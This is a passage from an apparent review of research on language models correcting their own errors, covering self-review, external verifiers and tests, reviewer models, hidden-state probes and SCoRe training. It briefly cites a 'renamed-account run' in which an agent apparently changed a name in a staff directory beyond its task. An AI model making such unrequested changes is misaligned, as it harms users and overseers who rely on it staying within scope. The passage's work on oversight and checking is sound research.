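Unlike a person, a harness can check the recipient of every message as thoroughly the thousandth time as the first. But if the check consists of asking a model to look over its own work, its answers could become as perfunctory as those of Allwood and Montgomery's participants.

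The table gives the possible counterparts, with the errors each might catch or miss. All of these are hypotheses.

| How people notice | Possible counterpart | Might catch | Might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the action itself | The model rereads a tool call before the harness runs it | Slips, such as a wrong recipient | A wrong plan carried out correctly |
| From the outcome | Tool results, or a fresh query of the system the agent changed | Failed commands and unexpected values | Silent effects, or results that fit a false belief |
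| From a constraint | Rejected calls and permission denials | Malformed or forbidden actions | Harmful actions the agent has permission to take, or a way around the block |
| From a routine check | A checklist that the harness runs at fixed points | Skipped steps | Steps that nobody put on the list |
| From another person | A separate reviewer with its own context and access to the system | Wrong diagnoses | Errors that both models' training makes plausible |

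## Language models reviewing their own answers without new information

The simplest way to check a language model's work is to ask the model to review it, without a test result, search or second opinion. Results vary widely. Zhang (2026) reports in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* that on the same test of causal reasoning, a review raised one model's accuracy by 28 percentage points and lowered another's by 41. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers set up the comparison. The best evidence for self-review comes from problems whose answers are easy to check, but even on those problems it can make answers worse.

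### The standard experiment

In the usual experiment, a model answers a question, criticises its answer and then uses the criticism to answer again. Some researchers skip the separate criticism and ask the model to revise its answer directly.

A model can correct an answer without correctly identifying what was wrong with it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) prints one example of a successful correction, in which GPT-3.5 had to calculate the cost of party bags for 16 invited friends. The bags were $2 each, and the question specified 0.75 bags per invitation because a quarter of guests don't turn up. The answer is $24, but GPT-3.5 allowed for the absent guests twice and got $18. When the researchers asked it to find problems with its answer, it identified the 0.75 figure as the error, although that figure was correct and came from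 the question. It then recalculated and got $24.

A gain in accuracy shows self-correction only if the experiment has the right controls. The model must decide when to stop revising, because an experimenter who stops it at the right answer is giving it information. The first prompt should include every instruction in the review prompt. Because a review takes extra computation, researchers should compare it with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over separately generated answers, using the same amount of computation for both.

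### How the early gains disappeared

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own output. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improved results by about 20% on average across a mix of tasks, but only modestly in mathematics. Kim and colleagues reported that self-correction added about 7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

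Huang and colleagues found that Kim's group had used oracle labels, which are the known correct answers, to decide when the model should stop revising. Reflexion, a similar method, used them the same way. The model could therefore never change a right answer to a wrong one. On a multiple-choice test, learning that an answer is wrong also rules out one of the options. Huang and colleagues ran the experiments with the labels and then without them. The third test, HotpotQA, requires combining several facts to answer each question. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

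| Model and test | First answer | With oracle labels | One review, no labels | Two reviews, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

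No score improved when the models reviewed their answers without access to the correct labels. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by about half. Huang and colleagues attribute this to wrong options that look plausible, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, but when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. GPT-4's losses were smaller and are less certain, because the researchers tested it on only 200 questions each from CommonSenseQA and GSM8K, where a drop from 82% to 80% is four fewer correct answers, and on 100 from HotpotQA.

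The problem with Self-Refine was its first prompt, not the use of oracle labels. In one task, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback step asked the model to identify any that were missing. Coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues clearly asked for all the concepts in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered this to 75.1%.

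In another test, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM8K problems, criticising one another's answers over two rounds. The debate reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per question. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%, so generating more independent answers was a better use of the computation than debate.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no study in which prompting alone had produced successful self-correction on general tasks. They found that self-correction worked well with reliable external feedback, that large-scale fine-tuning could enable it, and that a few tasks suited it exceptionally well. They also distinguished between improving a deliberately weak first answer and improving the best answer the model can give, a distinction many earlier papers had not clearly made.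 The first is much easier, but only the second is useful to someone who could have written a better prompt.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A model's review of its own answer can fail because the model doesn't find the error, or because it finds the error but can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and fixing errors separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. Models generally struggled to find mistakes in a chain of reasoning, even unambiguous ones. When the researchers told models where the mistake was and had them continue from that point, results improved on all five reasoning tasks.

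A mistake's location is a kind of oracle label, because it tells the model that there is a mistake as well as where it is. But the experiment suggests that an outside check could be enough if it can find the faulty step, even if it can't propose a repair. Tyen and colleagues also found that they could obtain locations without knowing the right answers.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* (2025) tested models on wrong answers to school and more advanced maths problems in which annotators had marked the first wrong step. Models failed to find the errors even when they could see the right solution. Finding where two pieces of reasoning diverge is evidently a different skill from solving the problem.

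In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight small models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on questions they had got wrong. Each model saw its own reasoning and the right answer, then wrote a hint meant to lead it to the solution without giving the answer away. When the models retried the questions with their own hints, accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average. Models trained to reason gained no more than the others, and longer hints went with smaller gains, often because they contained repetition or irrelevant text.

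Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails when it can see the right answer is unlikely to succeed without it. That is plausible, but their test also required the model to explain its error in a way that would help on a new attempt, which is harder than fixing the error. The test provides little evidence about larger models. Only wrong answers got a second attempt, so the test can't show how many right answers the same hints would have made wrong.

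### The same error in someone else's text

Sometimes a model can fix an error but doesn't do so when the error is its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replied. In the other, the wrong answer stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of corrections that disappear when the error moves into the model's reply:

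$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's correction rate when an error appears in its own reply instead of a user's message. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. At that average, a model that fixed 80% of errors in a user's message would fix only 28% of them in its own reply. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the question and the error were the same in both cases.

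Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In ordinary datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, the typical response contains no words like "wait" or "hold on" that signal a change of mind. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical response contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% and average accuracy more than doubled, with no further training.

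"Wait" may not be as easy a fix as it looks, because every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores don't measure how often it would make a model abandon a right answer. Zhang's comparison of five review prompts on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, gives some reason for concern. Prompts that pushed models harder to switch answers increased the spoiling of right answers more than the repair of wrong ones.

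The blind spot may also account for only a small part of the errors models make in practice. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, but this version of the test can't rule out other reasons. Presenting an agent with its own planned action as somebody else's proposal might therefore expose some slips, but it would probably leave most of the agent's wrong beliefs in place.

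### Why newer studies disagree

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable recent evidence. Scores rose after models reviewed their answers in 31 of 35 combinations of model and task, although many gains were small. The largest gains were on satisfiability problems, in which a model has to set a list of variables to true or false so that every one of a set of conditions holds. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. Mistral Large rose from 35% to 65% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%, and the review changed almost no right answers to wrong ones.

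Stav and colleagues' prompts make some of the other gains harder to interpret. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the first prompt told the model that it was "a precise short-answer engine", while the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. The gains were largest on tasks such as logic puzzles and tended to grow with the amount of reasoning a task required, as would be expected if the models had benefited from room to reason rather than from finding errors. The researchers checked that the revision prompts gave no extra facts about the task, but permission to reason can help as much as extra facts.

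The prompts can't explain all of the improvement. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the researchers also asked for step-by-step reasoning in the first prompt, and all five models still improved, by 1 to 7 points. But only two of these gains were statistically significant, and the researchers did not compare the review with a vote over repeated answers. Some of their prompts also presented the model's answer as someone else's. In the word game Wordle, for instance, the review prompt attributed the guess to "another player". If Tsui is right about the blind spot, that wording alone could make a model more critical.

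*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the CorrectBench benchmark and also reported gains. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A starting score below that suggests a problem with the first prompt or with how the answers were read. On GSM8K, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7%, while just asking the models to reason step by step reached 92.0%.

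On MATH, a set of harder problems, step-by-step prompting scored 72.6%, compared with 81.8% for Self-Refine. Each CorrectBench dataset had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Reflexion lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 19 points without outside tools and raised it by 3 points with them. Models with reasoning training gained little from any of the methods.

Zhang's study, which covers 29 open models and three tests, is larger and less favourable. Reviewing answers lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ. Some of the gains also start from suspiciously low scores. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, whereas the older but larger Llama-2 model in Huang and colleagues' tests scored 62% on its first attempt at a sample of the same questions. Much of the gain may therefore come from making up for a poor first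 prompt.

The rule for accepting revisions can also produce the result. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after its review. The harness kept the first answer unless the model explicitly asked for a change, and it applied this default to 432 answers. A cautious rule like this can protect right answers in practice, but that protection comes from the harness rather than from the model's ability to judge when to leave an answer alone.

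### Repair and spoiling rates

Three of these studies include enough detail to calculate how many wrong answers a review corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. The table shows these as shares of the answers that were initially wrong or right. Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that makes 24 from four given numbers. The figures from Wan and colleagues are for one round of Self-Refine.

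| Source | Model and task | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 76% → 94% | 74% | 0% |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (multiple choice) | 35% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Stav and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (multiple choice) | 84% → 85% | 25% | 3% |
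| Zhang | Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89% → 88% | 35% | 5% |
| Zhang | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 80% → 86% | 48% | 4% |
| Wan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Game of 24 | 17% → 34% | 33% | 65% |
| Wan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, Game of 24 | 85% → 52% | 33% | 45% |

The last two rows illustrate the break-even condition. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each corrected a third of their wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its score fell by 33 points while GPT-4o's doubled.

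An easily checked problem may still not suit self-review. Anyone can check a Game of 24 solution by doing the sum, but Self-Refine made DeepSeek-R1's results much worse. Stav and colleagues told their models to go through the conditions one by one, so self-review may require both a checkable task and a prompt that makes the model do the check. Wan and colleagues got better results by having a model restate the problem and its constraints before solving it again. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score on Game of 24 from 39% to 88%, and only 2% of all answers changed from right to wrong. However, they chose tasks on which earlier methods had failed, and a model that restates a problem and solves it again may not have found any error in its first attempt.

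Stronger models may also have less to gain because their remaining errors are harder to fix. Li (2026), as summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. A strong model would then be able to change even fewer right answers to wrong ones before self-review lowered its overall accuracy.

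None of these experiments had a flagship model released in 2026 review its own answers. Stav and colleagues did use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only to rate how much reasoning the BIG-Bench Extra Hard tasks needed and how easy their answers were to check. The newest models tested for self-correction, also in their study, were Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Large 2512. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the study, so the researchers used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro for three tasks. The results are a poor guide to the strongest current models, which may check more of their work before giving a first answer.

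### Signals inside the model

A model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text, might indicate that its answer is wrong even when its written output doesn't. Researchers can check for this with a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden states as input. They can record the states for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, train the probe on some of these examples and test it on the rest.

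If the probe predicted well on new questions, the hidden states would contain information related to correctness, but the model might not use it. The probe learns from labels that the model did not have when it answered, and it might only have learned to recognise hard questions, on which errors are more common. A harness could still use the probe to send doubtful answers to a person, even if the model never used the information.

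*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used a probe of this kind to study toxicity. The researchers repeatedly told a 7-billion-parameter model to make its text less toxic. The text improved and then levelled off, on average within six rounds, and the hidden states moved towards the pattern that the probe associated with harmless text. When the researchers inserted instructions to be immoral, the states moved the other way. The probe therefore tracked the kind of text the model was told to write. This result doesn't show that hidden states reveal factual or logical errors, because toxicity is a property of the text itself, whereas a wrong sum can read exactly like a right one.

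Tsui changed the hidden states of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. He took the difference between the average states for errors in the user's message and those for the same errors in the model's reply. This difference is a direction that represents whose turn the text belongs to. Shifting the states along it made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. This is stronger evidence than a probe's prediction because it shows that the direction affects behaviour. But the direction represents who wrote the text, not whether it is right, so the same shift might also make a model doubt its correct answers.

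Zhang tested a more practical version of the idea, in which signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer determined whether to request a review. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% with no review, 72.3% when every answer was reviewed and 86.0% when Zhang used the signals. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on the causal reasoning test, reviewing every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but accuracy stayed at 56.1% with the signals. Zhang calls these results exploratory because he could not trace all of them to saved records. They also show that detecting doubt is only part of the problem, since a model may be unsure of an answer it can't improve or confident in a wrong answer that a review would have fixed.

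## Correction with tests, tools and other reviewers

A model that reviews its own answer judges it with much the same knowledge that produced it. A failed test, a web page or a user's complaint can add information the model didn't have, and in most experiments this makes correction more reliable. But some models fail to act on accurate feedback, and most sources of feedback sometimes let errors through.

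### When checking is easier than solving

In a graph colouring problem, the solver must give every point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take very many attempts, but checking one only means looking at each connection once. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for solving the hardest of them.

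A small change to the question can remove this advantage. If someone claims that a large network has no valid colouring with three colours, there is no known quick way to check the claim in general. Agents' work has a similar problem. A program can easily check that a server is running, but checking that the agent damaged nothing else means looking everywhere the agent had access. Checking also saves little when it takes as much effort as doing the work. To judge whether a summary left out anything important, a reviewer has to read the whole document.

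Checking an answer may not be easier for a language model than producing one, even when it is for an ordinary program. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, argue that if models work largely by recalling similar text, the computational difficulty of a problem does little to predict how well they will do on it. When they asked GPT-4 to judge graph colourings, it rejected 113 of 118 correct ones, and its criticisms cited many connections that were not in the graphs. In Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

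### What each source of feedback guarantees

The table orders the common sources of feedback by how much their approval guarantees, starting with the strongest.

| Source | What approval establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof follows from its stated assumptions | The theorem may not be the one anybody needed |
| Compiler | The program obeys the rules of its language | Almost anything about what the program does |
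| Unit tests | The program gives the right output on the tested inputs | Its output on every other input |
| Retrieved document | A source agrees with the claim | The source may be mistaken, out of date or about something else |
| Another model | The reviewing model found no error | Errors that both models make |
| A person | Someone found the work acceptable | Errors they didn't notice or couldn't judge |

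In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) draw their main distinction between proof checkers, which never accept an invalid proof, and tests or model judges, which accept some wrong work. They consider it less serious for a checker to reject correct work, because the model can try again. That holds for proofs and programs, but an agent's failed attempt may have effects that remain when it tries again, such as a renamed account or a sent message.

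The ranking is based on how much a reviewer's approval proves, not on how useful the reviewer is. A proof checker needs a problem written in a formal language, and few office tasks are written that way. Reward models, which developers train to score other models' answers, can judge work for which there is no known answer. But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that many reward models become unreliable when the subject, the difficulty or the format of the reasoning changes. People come last, yet they may be the only reviewers who know what the task was for.

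### The signals behind the early results

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) gave models a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for maths. For a factual question, the model wrote a search query, received up to 400 characters from the top result, and used them to criticise and revise its answer, for up to three rounds. On AmbigNQ, a set of factual questions that can have several accepted answers, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 62.0%. It reached only 55.2% when the model had to write the evidence itself instead of searching. When the researchers let the model revise only answers they knew to be wrong, accuracy reached 69.6%, which suggests that the reviews had also led it to change some right answers to wrong ones.

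The interpreter helped less. On GSM8K, a review raised ChatGPT's score from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter's output and to 77.0% without it. On SVAMP, another set of maths problems, the score of the older model text-davinci-003 fell from 84.0% to 80.7% with or without the output. The interpreter's output shows what a program did when it ran, but a program can run without errors and still misrepresent the question.

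In the system that Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built, a model writes itself a short lesson after a failed attempt and reads it before the next one. The signal of failure differed between tasks:

- On HotpotQA, a program compared the answer with the known one. The model never saw the right answer, but this was still an oracle label.
- In programming, the model wrote its own unit tests and ran them. The results show what the code really does, but they can't expose a misunderstanding of the task that the tests share.
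- On ALFWorld's household tasks, one version of the harness called for a new attempt if the agent kept getting the same response to the same action for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions.

With that crude rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over 12 trials. The harness also reset the household before each new trial, so the agent never had to deal with the effects of a failed trial.

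Stechly and colleagues measured the value of a verifier separately from the value of its comments. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each of four kinds, with up to 15 rounds of feedback from either itself or a sound verifier, a program that applies the problem's exact rules and never accepts a wrong solution. Unlike an oracle label, a sound verifier doesn't require anyone to know the answer in advance, so it could also work in practice. In Blocksworld, the model plans a series of moves to stack blocks in a given arrangement, and the verifier follows the plan step by step. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the wording disguised. The table gives the percentage solved.

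| Task | One answer | GPT-4's own critique | Verifier reports only "wrong" | Verifier reports first error | Verifier picks from 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

GPT-4's scores fell on three of the four tasks when it critiqued its own answers, and rose on all four when a sound verifier checked them. Much of that gain did not depend on what the verifier reported, since asking the same question 15 times, with no record of earlier failures, often did about as well as explaining the error. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the model mainly supplied guesses. Blocksworld fits that conclusion less well. It was the only one of the four tasks where detailed feedback helped, and reporting the first error raised success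 from 60% to 87%, far above what fresh attempts achieved.

### Accurate feedback that models fail to use

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tried to make the feedback nearly perfect. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the right answer and a full solution where one existed, explained the error without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, up to ten times. The researchers tested three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine tasks, including trivia, competition maths and multiplying five-digit numbers.

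Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers estimated the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the valid feedback. On GPQA's science questions, the best models ended 3 to 8 percentage points below that estimate. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, they ended 15 to 25 points below it. AIME has only 30 problems, so that gap is roughly five to seven answers.

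Some of these failures are hard to explain by the difficulty of the task. A model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly by eliminating each option that had turned out to be wrong, but models often returned to the same one or two wrong options. Neither their confidence in their first answers nor their familiarity with the subject explained this. Generating 25 new answers at a time and discarding any that had already failed helped, but accuracy still fell short of the target. A harness can discard repeated answers without relying on the model to avoid them.

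An automated classifier attributed between 63% and 100% of Claude's remaining errors, depending on the task, to the model not following the feedback. That may overstate the problem, because a model can appear to ignore feedback when the feedback is vague or the answer key is doubtful. In one of the researchers' examples, Llama 4 Scout kept answering "wheat" when asked which crop began the Green Revolution. The feedback was to look again at the history, with no mention of another crop, and wheat is a defensible answer.

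*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed that ambiguity by using rules that a program can check exactly. Some tasks required a text of an exact length that kept certain phrases. Others required particular words in set positions, or a set number of sentences with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation. If the text was the wrong length, the program gave the current and target word counts and the number of words to add or delete. Nineteen models each attempted 480 cases of each kind, with up to eight revisions per case.

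Even with exact feedback, models satisfied all the rules in 55.5% of cases on average. Success rates varied widely between models. Qwen3 1.7B succeeded in 17.4% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 99.8%. Model size alone did not explain the differences, because Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter version and far more than Qwen3 32B at 56.0%. The quality of the first draft did not explain them either. When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B revised the same GLM-written drafts, Llama succeeded 85.4% of the time and GLM 8.3%. One Qwen model typically left a text's length unchanged when the program asked for anything between ten words fewer and 20 more.

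Depending on the kind of task, 79% to 90% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft exactly. The researchers deleted the earlier dialogue from some of these runs, keeping only the task, the current draft and its feedback. On the length tasks, this made Llama 3.1 8B 42 percentage points more likely to stop repeating itself at the next step, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 22%. On some other tasks and models, deleting the dialogue made repetition more common. A harness can usefully stop a run that has begun to repeat itself, but clearing the history does not reliably fix the problem.

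The near-perfect scores show that failure to use exact feedback is a weakness of particular models, and the strongest models had largely overcome it on these tasks by mid-2026. But correcting a word count is a narrow skill. Jiang, Liu and colleagues did not test incomplete feedback or an environment that changes between revisions, and agents usually have to deal with both.

### Wrong work that passes the tests

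Repeated guessing worked for Stechly and colleagues because their verifiers never accepted a wrong solution. Ordinary unit tests can accept wrong programs, so each new attempt is another chance for one to pass. In an example from Stroebl and colleagues, a model had to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. Its function also rounded decimals down to whole numbers, but passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

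Let $r$ be the chance that an attempt is right and $q$ the share of wrong attempts that pass the tests. If the tests accept every right program, the chance that an accepted program is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)q}$$

For a given task, more attempts cannot make an accepted program more trustworthy, because the formula does not include the number of attempts. Across a mixture of tasks, later acceptances are less trustworthy because the easy tasks pass first and the harder ones remain.

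Stroebl and colleagues estimated the quantities for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They classed 58% of the tasks as easy for the model, meaning each attempt had an 87% chance of producing a correct program, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. A quarter of incorrect programs passed the tests. Retrying each of 1,000 tasks until a program passes gives these results.

| Attempt | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Tasks left |
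|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 559 | 110 | 331 |
| 2 | 85 | 61 | 184 |
| 3 | 28 | 39 | 117 |
| 4 | 16 | 25 | 76 |

Among programs that pass the tests on the first attempt, right ones outnumber wrong ones by five to one. By the third attempt, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and more wrong programs than right ones pass. If the retries continued until every task had passed, the pass rate would be 100%, but only about 716 programs would be right and 284 would be wrong.

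The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If the harm equals the benefit of a right program, the model should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best, and if it is more than about five times the benefit, the model should not attempt the tasks at all. These figures leave out computing costs. The calculation also assumes that every wrong program is equally likely to pass the tests, but experiments on recorded samples gave similar results. When the harm was four times the benefit, five attempts or fewer was best for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested.

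Stroebl and colleagues ran programs that had already passed one set of tests against much larger sets of hidden tests, and found that false passes were more common among weaker models' programs. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The models are old, and better tests would reduce the effect, which came largely from tasks with poor tests. The experiment also used independent attempts. An agent that sees which test failed and edits its code until it passes might reach a false pass sooner.

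### When the reviewer is another model

A reviewing model can catch errors that no test covers, but adding more reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of errors. If a second reviewer's misses are independent, the pair misses 4%. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the first, and half of the first reviewer's misses are errors that every copy would miss, the pair misses about 11%, and adding more copies can't bring this below 10%.

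Using a different model as the reviewer may help. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found that different models stayed stuck on mostly different questions despite feedback. This suggests that their weaknesses differ, although failing to solve the same questions is not the same as missing the same errors. The reviewer also has to be capable enough. Liu, Xu and colleagues report that a model's ability to judge solutions is closely related to its ability to produce them, especially in maths and code. A reviewer may therefore be least reliable on the problems where the agent most needs one.

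Models can also be lenient towards their own work, as Tsui's blind-spot experiments showed. Sending the work to the reviewer as a separate request moves it out of the model's own reply, but does not make the verdict accurate. Stechly and colleagues did this with GPT-4, which accepted 19% of wrong Blocksworld plans and rejected 15% of right ones. On graph colourings it accepted only 6.5% of wrong answers, because it rejected nearly everything. A low rate of false approvals therefore shows little about a reviewer's accuracy unless the rate of false alarms is also known.

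A test suite checks only the finished program, while a reviewing model can also read the reasoning that led to it. The model can then find the first wrong step, and Tyen and colleagues showed that knowing where an error is can be enough for a model to fix it. It can also notice when a right answer was reached by a wrong method. But a reviewer that reads the reasoning may accept a false statement without checking it, as HyperAgent's planner did.

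Research on reward models gives only an indirect comparison. Some of these models score a whole response and others score each step. Liu, Xu and colleagues find that scoring each step is often better for choosing between long solutions, if the steps have reliable labels. But both kinds of model are given the reasoning, so this finding does not show how well a reviewer would do with the result alone. A cautious arrangement would have one reviewer inspect the result first, without the agent's account of it. A second reviewer would read the trace only if the first found a problem, to find where it arose.

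### Work that nobody has specified

All these checks compare the work with a standard, whether a theorem, a set of tests, a document or a reviewer's idea of the task. They can't enforce a requirement that the standard omits. In the renamed-account run, tests of the outcome alone would have missed the false name. To catch it, someone would have had to add the condition that the staff directory stay unchanged.

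Users can fill some of these gaps, because they can object to a result without specifying in advance what they wanted. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a 2026 paper, measured how much this adds. Models revised flawed responses, some deliberately corrupted and others from more natural data, with or without feedback on the problem. On the more natural data, a larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without feedback and 89% with it. A smaller model went from 26% to 53%. The larger model could therefore find most of the problems alone, but it needed someone to point out a substantial minority of them.

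For an agent, such feedback may come too late, since a user often learns of a wrong action from its effects. A harness can help earlier, even without knowing what the right result is. Before and after the run, it can record the state of the systems the agent may change, then list every difference. Someone can read the list to see whether the agent did anything else. In the renamed-account run, the list would have included the agent's new name. A person would still have to decide which changes were acceptable, either case by case or by writing a rule.

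## Training models to correct themselves

The methods described so far change the model's prompt or add checks around the model. Developers can also train a model to correct itself. Training it on examples of corrections works poorly. Rewarding it for right answers works better, but much of the gain comes from better first answers and from leaving right answers unchanged. A smaller share comes from fixing wrong answers.

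### Why copying corrections fails

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried two ways of teaching self-correction by example. In the first, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer maths problems and review its answers, kept only the cases where a wrong answer became right, and trained the model to imitate them. In the second, they paired wrong answers with right ones to the same problems, as though the right answer were a revision of the wrong one. They then repeated both with added examples in which a right answer stayed right.

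The table compares these with SCoRe, the researchers' own method. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the published results.

| Training | First answer right | Right after review | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12 | 35 |
| Successful revisions, plus right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 6 | 4 |
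| Wrong and right answers paired | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11 | 7 |
| Paired answers, plus right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2 |

The model trained only on successful revisions had no training examples of leaving an answer alone, and it changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Adding such examples made this less common, but it also reduced the number of wrong answers that were corrected, in one case to zero. Kumar and colleagues measured how much text changed between the first and second answers and found that the trained models often changed nothing.

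The other problem is that the errors in the examples aren't the trained model's own. During training on paired answers, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model and worse at correcting its own. Similarly, with code, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs after training on pairs, up from 47.3%, but reviewing its own programs lowered its score from 56.1% to 54.3%.

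### SCoRe

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore practises on its own current errors. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded a model for the second of two answers, both answers improved and the gap between them did not grow. The model had learned to get the first answer right and repeat it, which can score as well on the training problems as correcting a bad first answer.

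SCoRe discourages this in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for a correct second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. Since it can't improve the first answer much, it has to learn to change the second.

In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the model receives a bonus for improvement. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total, leaving out a small penalty for drifting from the original model, is

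$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)$$

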